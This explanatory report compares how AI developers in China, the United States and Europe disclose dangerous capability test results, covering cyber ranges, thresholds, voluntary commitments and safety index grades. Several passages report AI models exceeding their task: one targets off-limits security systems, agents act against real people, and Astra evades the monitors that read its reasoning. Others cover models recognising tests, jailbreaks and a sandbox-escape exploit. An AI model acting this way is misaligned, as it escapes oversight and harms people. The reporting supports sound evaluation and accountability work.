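# Disclosure of dangerous capability test results by AI developers in China, the United States and Europe

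## What a dangerous capability result is and who gets to see it

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Researchers call these tests dangerous capability evaluations. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting them, notes that they are part of companies' own safety policies, voluntary commitments to the White House and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Many developers publish some results in a document that accompanies the model, usually called a system card and sometimes a model card. Other results go to a government office that keeps them private, or to nobody outside the company. Who gets to see a result matters most when the test finds a dangerous ability, and it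 depends partly on law, commercial interest and habit, which differ between China, the United States and Europe.

### One test, from task to threshold

A developer might worry that criminals could use its new model to break into company networks. To test this, it could build a small network for a fictitious firm, with a mail server, some office computers and a valuable database. Security specialists call such a practice network a cyber range. In this example, reaching the database takes 20 steps in order, such as finding an exposed machine, stealing a password and moving to the next machine. A skilled human would need about two working days. The testers give the model ordinary hacking tools, a goal and a limit on how much text it may generate, and let it try ten times.

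Suppose a model reaches the database in two of ten attempts at a 20-step attack and, in the other eight, stalls on average after step 11. The testers could honestly report that the model succeeds 20% of the time, that it completes 64% of the attack on average (12.8 of 20 steps), or that it can take over the network, because an attacker with five independent tries at 20% each has a 67% chance of getting in at least once. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is also wide, from about 3% to 56%.

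The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that it estimated would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Performance was still improving at the limit on how much text the model could use. A newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts when AISI tested it. A score therefore applies to one version of a model at one text limit, and a published score that omits either is hard to use.

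A developer needs a threshold, fixed in advance, to decide whether a test score means the model is too dangerous. Many developers now publish such thresholds in a policy known as a frontier safety framework. The thresholds tend to draw on two ideas, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers: the model lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, or it carries out a whole cyberattack without human help.

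Whether a result counts as dangerous depends heavily on the exact wording of the developer's threshold. One of Meta's thresholds is the "automated end-to-end compromise of a best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment". If the imagined network ran outdated software, two break-ins out of ten would not meet it. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on "uplift", the help a model adds to what an attacker could do anyway, and a test without a human attacker provides little evidence of that. Anthropic's wording covers a model that can significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, and a reviewer could argue the imagined case either way. The forum admits that words like "significant" leave the decision to the developer's judgement.

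Testers can answer the complaint about weak targets by hardening them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger defences and no planted way in, which two OpenAI models solved in every completed run. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the faster model took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. But the headline leaves out that no human defenders were watching, that AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. It also leaves out that AISI thought a bigger budget or a human steering the model could improve the results.

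Developers may also report only that they cannot rule out a dangerous capability. A model reaches "Critical", the top level for cyber ability in OpenAI's framework, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could not rule out this level for its coming model Astra. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

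### Three kinds of unfavourable result

The imagined test produces one kind of bad result, a finding that the model can do something dangerous. OpenAI made that finding about Astra on 1 September. It concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold, partly because the model had built a working attack that escaped a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying machine.

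Another kind of bad result concerns safeguards, the measures that stop a capable model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals and filters. They fail when a user finds a jailbreak, a way of wording a forbidden request so that the model complies. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused only 59%, although other filters backed up its refusals. OpenAI published the lower figure as a baseline for Astra's better one, which is an easier way to disclose a poor result.

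Other results concern harmful behaviour that nobody asked for. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking exercises and deliberately left the surrounding security systems accessible, although they were off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, targeted those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which AI agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests in response.

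Some findings show both weak safeguards and bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day the company released Astra, reports that the model could sometimes evade the monitors that read its written reasoning, at least when testers pushed it to try. Those monitors are a safeguard against the model's own behaviour, so the finding fits both categories.

Mixing these kinds of result makes them hard to interpret. A tester who leaves the refusals on during a capability test cannot tell whether a low score means that the model was unable to do the task or declined it. McCaslin and colleagues list reporting only on the safeguarded version among the selective practices they worry about, because it makes the model look less dangerous than it may prove once someone finds a jailbreak. The problem is worse for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run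 and alter. Users can remove the refusals, and then only the capability result still applies.

### When a bad score sells the product

Cyber results are hard to classify as "unfavourable" because the skill that finds a flaw for an attacker also finds it for the person who has to repair it, and companies pay for the repair. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a "leap" in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. It treated this as dangerous enough to justify an initiative of more than $100 million to secure important software. Sceptics replied that Anthropic was exaggerating, a charge that makes sense if a safety warning can also advertise the model.

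Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concluded from public evidence that the abilities were not just hype. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure the ability to exploit flaws. Epoch AI thought the advance in finding flaws was less clear, since earlier models were already good at it and spending on the search had risen sharply. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* similarly cites Astra's perfect score on a hacking benchmark as proof that it "drastically outperforms" its predecessor.

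Not every such announcement is just marketing. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections, and it restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions. Both measures cost money. Still, publishing a high cyber score is weak evidence that a developer is willing to publish results that hurt it. Reports of failed safeguards and misbehaving agents are better evidence, because hardly any customer wants a model with those problems.

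### Four questions to ask of any disclosure

Developers disclose results in such different forms that comparing them requires a fixed set of questions. Four questions are enough: who learns the result, when, in what detail, and who can check it.

A dangerous capability result may go to the public, a regulator, an outside evaluator or the developer's customers. Public disclosure means that anyone can read the result and the result names the model. Regulator-only reporting means that a public authority receives the result and does not publish it. Outside evaluators often know a result because they produced it, and customers may learn one under contract. A regulator with the right powers can act on a private report, but other governments and scientists at other institutions cannot use a result they have not seen.

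A result can come out before release, at release or later, and all three happened with Astra. OpenAI gave its first warning 27 days before release and published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on release day, 3 September. AISI's results on the hardened network came out on 1 December, almost three months after customers began using the model. A late result still helps defenders prepare, but it cannot inform the decision to release, which a developer usually cannot reverse for an open-weight model.

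McCaslin and colleagues offer the most usable standard for how much detail developers should report, drawn up with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. They wrote it for chemical and biological tests, but much of it also applies to cyber tests. Readers can use it to check whether a developer states the exact version tested, the safeguards active at the time, the number of runs, how humans perform on the same task, and what score would have "ruled in" or "ruled out" the danger. Publishing every detail of a weapons-related test can teach a malicious reader how to cause harm. McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public document, show them to an independent third party, and publish that party's statement alongside the results.

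Checking is the hardest of the four. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies choose. "Entirely" is a slight overstatement, given AISI's work, but even a government tester needs the developer's cooperation to examine a closed model with its safeguards off. Open-weight models are the exception, since any competent laboratory can download and test them without asking the developer.

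Five public bodies recur as recipients, rule-makers or testers:

- TC260 is China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, and it also drafts most of the country's AI safety standards.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's internet regulator.
- The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and receives developers' safety reports on the most capable ones.
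- CAISI, the US government's testing centre, sits in the Commerce Department and now bears the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026); PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that its staff now report informally to a White House office.
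- AISI is a research organisation within Britain's science department, as AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states. It tests models and publishes results under their names, but it is not a regulator.

### Why silence is hard to read

Developers often disclose no result at all. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, tabulated what eight developers had each reported about a recent model. Many cells contain only the words "Not Mentioned", including those for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba under cybersecurity and those for Meta and xAI under the ability to automate AI research. Both Chinese and American developers therefore have gaps in their reporting.

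An empty cell can mean three things. The developer may never have run the test, in which case nobody knows the answer. It may have run the test, got a reassuring result and not bothered to publish it. Or it may have found something bad and withheld it. A partial statement can rule out some of these possibilities. Meta, for example, mentioned in its document on Llama 4 that it had carried out evaluations for chemical and biological weapons, but it did not give its methods or classify the risk. We therefore know that Meta ran tests, but not whether the results were reassuring.

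If developers publish good results more readily than bad ones, a developer's silence can suggest a bad result, but only to the extent that the reader knows a test took place. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of 60 developers run a test and a third of those tests go badly. Developers publish 80% of the good results and 20% of the bad ones. Then 42 developers are silent, of whom 30 never tested, 4 had good results and 8 had bad ones, so about 19% of silent developers are withholding a bad result. If all 60 ran the test and the other rates stayed the same, only 24 would be silent, and 16 of them, or 67%, would be withholding a bad result.

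Silence about cyber scores is even harder to interpret. If a high score helps to sell a model, a developer may stay silent because its score was embarrassingly low. Even a published, reassuring result may be wrong. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Disclosure rules cannot fix a test that the model recognizes as a test. Medicine does have a remedy for the narrower problem of not knowing whether anyone ran the test. Public registries list a trial when it begins, so outsiders can see when its results fail to appear.

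## What developers promised to publish: the Seoul and Chinese industry commitments

Developers in China, the United States and Europe have voluntarily promised to tell the public about their models' abilities and limits. Sixteen companies did so at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and seventeen Chinese companies signed a similar text that December. Neither group promised to publish the result of any particular test. The biggest difference between the two texts is that only the Seoul signatories promised to decide in advance how much risk would make them stop developing or deploying a model.

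### The Seoul commitments

The companies that signed *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu from China. Each promised to publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could bring the risk back below those thresholds.

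The signatories also promised to "publicly report" the capabilities, limitations and suitable uses of their models or systems. Paragraph VII commits them to "public transparency" about how they carry out risk assessments and apply thresholds and safeguards. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company makes that judgment itself. It should still share the withheld details with trusted parties such as its home government, but only "as appropriate".

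If the earlier hypothetical model, which broke into a practice network in two of ten attempts, belonged to a Seoul signatory, the company would have to compare that result with its threshold. It could then publish a general description of its cyber tests, leave out the two successes and argue that it had been transparent about its process. A stricter reader could reply that paragraph VII covers checking for a breach of the threshold, so the company must at least announce a breach. The wording allows both readings, and the signatories gave nobody the power to decide between them.

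They did not appoint anyone to check compliance either. Under paragraph VIII, a company explains how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in assessing its risks and its adherence to its own framework, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

### The Chinese commitments

The China AI Industry Alliance (2024) published six commitments, and Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent were among the first to sign them. The alliance has close ties to the state. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that China's industry ministry guides the alliance and that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, announced the commitments.

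Under Commitment V, companies promise to disclose their "safety and security governance measures" and to give clear information about a model's capabilities, fields of use and limitations. They also promise to inform the public of potential risks through "model documentation, service agreements, or others", so a general warning in the terms of service would arguably be enough.

In Commitment II, companies promise to have specialist teams attack their models before each release or update, a practice called red-teaming, but they do not promise to publish the results. For large models, the testing priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, along with performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are not on the list, so a company could keep this promise without running a dangerous capability evaluation. Commitment VI includes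 a promise to share findings "with the public transparently", but it concerns research into frontier safety, and a company could reasonably say that it does not cover routine tests before release.

Unlike the Seoul text, the Chinese text gives no grounds for withholding information. Its signatories hardly need any, because they did not promise to publish individual results. They also did not promise to share withheld details with their government, although Chinese law separately requires some filings.

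AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the Chinese commitments as closely mirroring the Seoul ones, which is fair for red-teaming and reporting capabilities but not for thresholds. Chinese signatories promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines" but do not commit to stopping if a model crosses one. Singer suggests that Beijing wanted AI to lift the economy and that red lines might have looked too restrictive. He also notes that the Chinese text goes further on data security and infrastructure, and specifically mentions safety measures for open-source projects.

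Nobody has a defined duty to check the Chinese promises either. The signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders" without naming any. The alliance's link to the ministry may still give its text more weight than a purely private pledge would have. Singer notes that the alliance's recommendations and an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020 laid the groundwork for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

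Three companies signed both texts: Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. The organisers of the Seoul commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu joined at the time. MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty signatories. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed only the Chinese text, so they never promised to publish the kind of framework that the Seoul commitments call for.

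### Who published a framework

METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, tracks which Seoul signatories have published a framework. By December 2025, its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve of the twenty as having done so. The table sorts them by the country where each company is headquartered.

| Country | Signatories | Published a framework | Had not published one |
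|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | 3 | 0 | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |
| France | 1 | 0 | Mistral AI |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | 1 | 1 | None |

IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

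The Chinese companies that signed in Seoul made the same promise as the American ones but had not published a framework. Three companies are too few to show that nationality explains the gap, especially as the French company Mistral had not published one either. Z.ai and Mistral still had none when evidence collection for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ended in June 2026. Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that the index penalises open models, because the businesses that use them decide how to deploy them and which safety controls to add. But the Seoul text contains no exemption for open-weight models, and Meta published a framework while it was releasing such models.

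METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that only nine of the twelve published frameworks set capability thresholds, nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework has none of the three. A developer that sets no threshold does not have to report that a model reached one. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the commitments companies did make were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

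### What the Chinese alliance did next

In July 2025, seven months after signing the Chinese commitments, DeepSeek and other large companies reportedly published accounts of how they had carried them out. That month CAICT's president, who is also the alliance's secretary-general, presented an expanded text in Shanghai called the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. The Chinese security news site Secrss (2025) reported that the framework added promises to prevent frontier AI risks and to cooperate internationally. CAICT planned to put it into practice with the signatories through disclosure and "test verification".

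This follow-up is more organised than what the Seoul text provides for. But a company can describe its safety teams and procedures at length and fully satisfy Commitment V without giving a score for any named model. The Future of Life Institute lists DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba under the July 2025 text but counts all three as having no safety framework of their own.

In early February 2026, thirteen Chinese companies signed another set of commitments led by the alliance, on the safety of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Agents became a national concern within weeks, as an agent program called OpenClaw spread quickly in China and several government agencies warned about its security. The alliance responded by collecting best practices from cloud providers and running security tests, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the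 consultancy Concordia AI.

The agent pledge extends the alliance's work to products that can act as well as answer questions. The newsletter does not mention any promise to publish results, but CAICT's own practice suggests what publication might look like. In early 2026, CAICT tested agents that run on users' devices and publicly reported that they seldom produced harmful content, but that many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. However, AI Safety in China notes that CAICT has historically anonymised the results it publishes, so a customer would not learn which products failed.

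### How the promise to stop became conditional

The American companies had promised more, but some have since withdrawn part of what they promised. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. The institute campaigns for stronger action on AI risk, and Axios cautioned that several of its seven reviewers are prominent researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. The reviewers' grades are therefore open to dispute, though anyone can check how the wording of the pledges changed.

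Anthropic's commitments are the easiest to trace. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original 2023 policy as requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. The 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, instead sets out recommendations for the whole industry and states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

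Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models powerful enough to compress two years of recent AI progress into one. If it has a clear lead over its competitors, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will wait until its own protections are as good. Neither promise applies if a rival with weak safeguards is close behind, which is the kind of race in which a developer would lose the most by keeping a promise to stop. Anthropic did retain other promises that apply regardless of what competitors do, including its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons.

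Meta's earlier framework was equally direct. METR quotes it as saying "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. Meta issued a new framework in April 2026, and the Future of Life Institute reported that the company had backslid on its pause commitments. One reviewer wrote that OpenAI's framework now "leaves room for adjustments on requirements contingent upon competitor behaviors". However, OpenAI later delayed Astra, which showed that a weaker promise does not always mean less caution in practice.

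Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for its change. It had found thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. To illustrate the third, it cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". In the policy itself, Anthropic also argues that the world may end up less safe if a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, because the careless ones would then set the pace of development.

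The collective-action argument is reasonable, but if every developer makes its promise depend on the others, each can point to a competitor as its reason for continuing. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it loosened the promise before a rival had forced it to choose. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, defends the change by arguing that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have taken the policy as more binding than that.

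The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why, as Anthropic did. But it also commits them not to develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be kept below the threshold, with no exception for competition. Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with that commitment, and the Seoul signatories set up no procedure for identifying such conflicts.

The ambiguity of thresholds matters most for disclosure. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are not enough to establish that it is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results remained ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Developers in this position will seldom be able to confirm that a model has crossed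 a threshold. More often they will have to say that they cannot rule it out, and a promise to report only confirmed breaches would miss those cases.

Anthropic strengthened its promise to publish in the same policy revision that weakened its promise to stop. It committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, with test results and its reasons for continuing, and to acknowledging when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. It may remove material for legal, commercial, privacy or public safety reasons. An outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version only if the report covers a model above Anthropic's "highly capable" threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions are met, and in February 2026 it said its current models did not yet require such a review. METR's *Published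 company policies* lists four revisions since then, the latest being version 3.4.

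## How much developers in China, the US and Europe publish

Chinese developers rarely publish safety test results for named models. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published result to only 31 (3.6%), according to *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), China Economic Review's summary of a Reuters story. Nobody appears to have counted American or European releases the same way. The nearest thing to a comparison is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which gave one company from each region a failing grade in summer 2026.

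### The SemiAnalysis count

Four of the nine companies, Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent, are large internet platforms. The other five, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai, are newer companies that specialise in AI. For each release, SemiAnalysis looked for a specific published result for that version of the model. Tests of harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks and privacy all qualified, according to *研究公司称中国AI开发商只为一小部分模型公布安全测试结果* (2026), an account of the Reuters story in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. A general statement that the company had trained or evaluated the model for safety did not qualify.

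Most of the results came out after customers could use the model. The median delay for these late results was 42 days and the longest was 349 days, according to Antipov's (2026) report for the Russian news site SecurityLab, *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*.

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Result published at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Result published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
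| Result published, timing not reported | 6 | 0.7% |
| Neither a result nor complete silence | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The 13 releases between the two main groups probably came with general safety statements, which SemiAnalysis did not count as results.

A release needed only a privacy test to count among the 31, so even 3.6% overstates how often these companies report on dangerous capabilities. Only three of the nine launch-day documents, covering about 0.35% of all releases, included tests of cyber or biological capability. According to Antipov, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a full evaluation of this kind. SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had published results covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks for a frontier text model. Loss of control is the danger that a model acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop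 it.

Press accounts of the count do not break the 31 results down by company, so they do not show whether the newer companies disclose more than the platforms. GLM-5.3 is some evidence that they do, but it is a single model.

### How far to trust the 3.6%

Counting small variants separately increases the total number of releases. Developers often release one model in several sizes and formats, and few people would expect a separate biology test for each. If a developer releases one model in eight versions and publishes full results only for the largest, it has disclosed results for 12.5% of its releases but 100% of its model families.

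Counting families instead of releases would therefore raise the Chinese figure, perhaps by a lot, but it would probably still be low. Even if each of the 31 results came from a different family, the 857 releases would have to belong to only 62 families for half of the families to have a published result. That is about seven families per company in almost six years, which seems too few for companies that averaged 95 releases each.

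Old releases also lower the rate. The count begins in 2021, three years before companies made their promises in Seoul and more than three before the Chinese pledge. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, are a better test because they are mostly recent. Antipov reports that 93% of them had no published result. The remaining 7% is still very low, but it is about twice the overall rate and arguably the fairer figure, since these models are also among the most capable.

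SemiAnalysis could count only disclosed tests. Companies may have privately tested many of the 813 silent releases, as both China Economic Review and Lianhe Zaobao note. The count can also miss tests by outsiders. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes evaluations that CAICT, the state think tank behind the Chinese pledge, released in July 2025. They covered two models from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu, now Z.ai. Of these 15 models, CAICT rated one a "controllable" risk, three low and nine medium; the other two presumably ranked higher. But CAICT anonymises most of its results, so a count of named models misses them.

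The count also stopped too early to include the outside report that DeepSeek later commissioned on its own model.

Resolving these problems could change the Chinese rate but would not show whether it is lower than the rate elsewhere. The SemiAnalysis report gives no comparable figures for American developers, as Lianhe Zaobao points out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published system cards or safety reports for some of their major frontier models, but the Chinese rate of 3.6% is a share of all releases, not only major ones. A fair comparison would count every small variant that American companies and Mistral released over the same period, apply the same definition of a result, and settle whether a flagship model's system card also covers its smaller versions. Researchers who study clinical trials avoid much of this argument because a registry fixes in advance which studies belong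 in the total.

A count of comparable flagship models would very likely show that the leading American developers publish dangerous capability test results far more often than Chinese and European developers. The size of the gap across all releases is unknown.

### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute applies one method to all three regions, but it grades safety practices in general, and publishing test results is only part of that. For its summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents and a 35-question survey. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains that matched their expertise, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

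The institute converts letter grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the domains, so a company's record on testing for dangerous capabilities counts no more than, for example, its corporate governance.

The table shows the overall grades and the grades in the two domains closest to disclosure. Risk Assessment covers a company's tests for dangerous capabilities, how openly it describes them and whether outsiders checked them. Information Sharing covers transparency more broadly. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, so it appears here as American.

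| Company | Country | Overall grade | Score | Risk Assessment | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | 2.01 | C+ | B- |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | D- | D |
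| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

The five American companies' grades average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies' grades average 0.74. But the gap between two American companies, Anthropic and xAI, is about twice the gap between those averages, so a developer's country is only a limited guide to its grade. Too few European companies were graded for a useful average. The institute chose companies partly for how capable their models were and partly to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia, so Mistral's last place is weak evidence about European developers in general.

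The index also shows no clear difference between newer companies and large platforms. Z.ai and Alibaba have nearly the same score, while DeepSeek's is well below both.

Despite its name, the Information Sharing domain is a loose fit for comparing disclosure. None of its ten indicators directly measures whether a company published an unfavourable test result. One covers whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and another whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, so a company could publish every bad result it had and still lose marks on both.

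The Risk Assessment grades are a better measure of openness about dangerous capabilities than the overall grades, which place xAI below Z.ai and Alibaba. In Risk Assessment, xAI received a D-, while Mistral and all three Chinese companies received an F. If we average only the two domains in the table and count an F as zero, xAI rises from seventh to fifth, ahead of every Chinese company, and DeepSeek ties with Mistral.

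The institute gave the reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation in each domain so that they would not judge Chinese companies purely by the Western habit of publishing documents. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, is a professor at Renmin University in China. But the institute could grade companies only on the information it could find. It acknowledges that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official company reports are truthful.

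### Why xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed

xAI was the narrowest failure. A score of 0.65 is just below the 0.7 that corresponds to a D-, and the company had a D in the previous edition, for which the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 8 November 2025. Much of the damage came from outside the field of dangerous capability tests. xAI received an F for current harms, where reviewers cited reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual abuse material and to "nudify" people, including minors.

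One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, including a lack of data on whether its models could automate AI research. xAI has published a framework with thresholds, but it has no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that crosses one. The Future of Life Institute also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company.

DeepSeek failed for reasons that mostly apply to Z.ai and Alibaba too. None of the three has published a safety framework or a whistleblower policy, and the institute gave them nearly identical advice, warning that deferring entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity". Z.ai and Alibaba avoided failing because of two fairly modest advantages: reviewers credited them with dedicated safety teams, and their models did better on standard safety benchmarks. DeepSeek's low grade also describes the company before its V4 model,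 which came out after the institute had chosen which companies to grade. The institute had kept DeepSeek in the index for one more edition even though it had no model in the top ten at the time.

Mistral, new to the index, received an F in five of the six domains. It had no framework and did badly on safety benchmarks, and the institute says its leaders "consistently" downplay the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. Mistral's complaint that the index penalises open models has some merit, since DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba also release open-weight models and rank low. But all three scored higher than Mistral, so openness cannot fully explain its low score.

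The three failing companies and Alibaba did not answer the survey. Z.ai was the only Chinese company that did. Because a response earns credit under one indicator and supplies evidence for others, some of the gap between companies' scores may reflect their willingness to deal with this institute.

### Which dangers companies report on

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind documented tests across the main categories of danger. To bring out their models' full capabilities, they tested "helpful-only" versions, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests, and gave the models extra software tools. Two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the broadest range of risks. Another praised Anthropic's tests for loss of control, which examine whether a model can do AI research on its own and whether it schemes against its operators. Google DeepMind was slightly behind because its model cards gave less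 detail.

Meta had expanded its testing since the previous edition but published no evaluation of whether its models could manipulate people. Reviewers also judged its framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks.

The institute found "little to no substance to assess" for the three Chinese companies and Mistral. Alibaba was a partial exception on harmful behaviour, because reviewers credited it with being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to act against users' intentions.

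A developer can say little about what its model could help someone do and still be fairly open about how it built the model. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, quotes DeepSeek's acknowledgement that web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek added that its own model may have indirectly learned from them, which is an awkward admission for a competitor.

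The leading American companies also have important gaps. According to the Future of Life Institute, no company ran a human uplift trial on the flagship model that its index assessed. Such a trial compares how far people with and without the model get on the same task. This omission is especially awkward for Google DeepMind, because its cyber threshold depends on uplift.

Outsiders also have little assurance that the published results are right. Reviewers found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, noting that Anthropic had "no independent audit" and Google DeepMind had "no formal audit". OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay their outside testers, which the reviewers saw as a limit on independence. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to use inside the company, and it reported that outsiders finished testing only after staff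 had been using the model widely for some time.

The index closed before several major releases, including OpenAI's Astra in September 2026, so it does not show whether the documents published with those models filled any of these gaps.

### Scores for promises to share results

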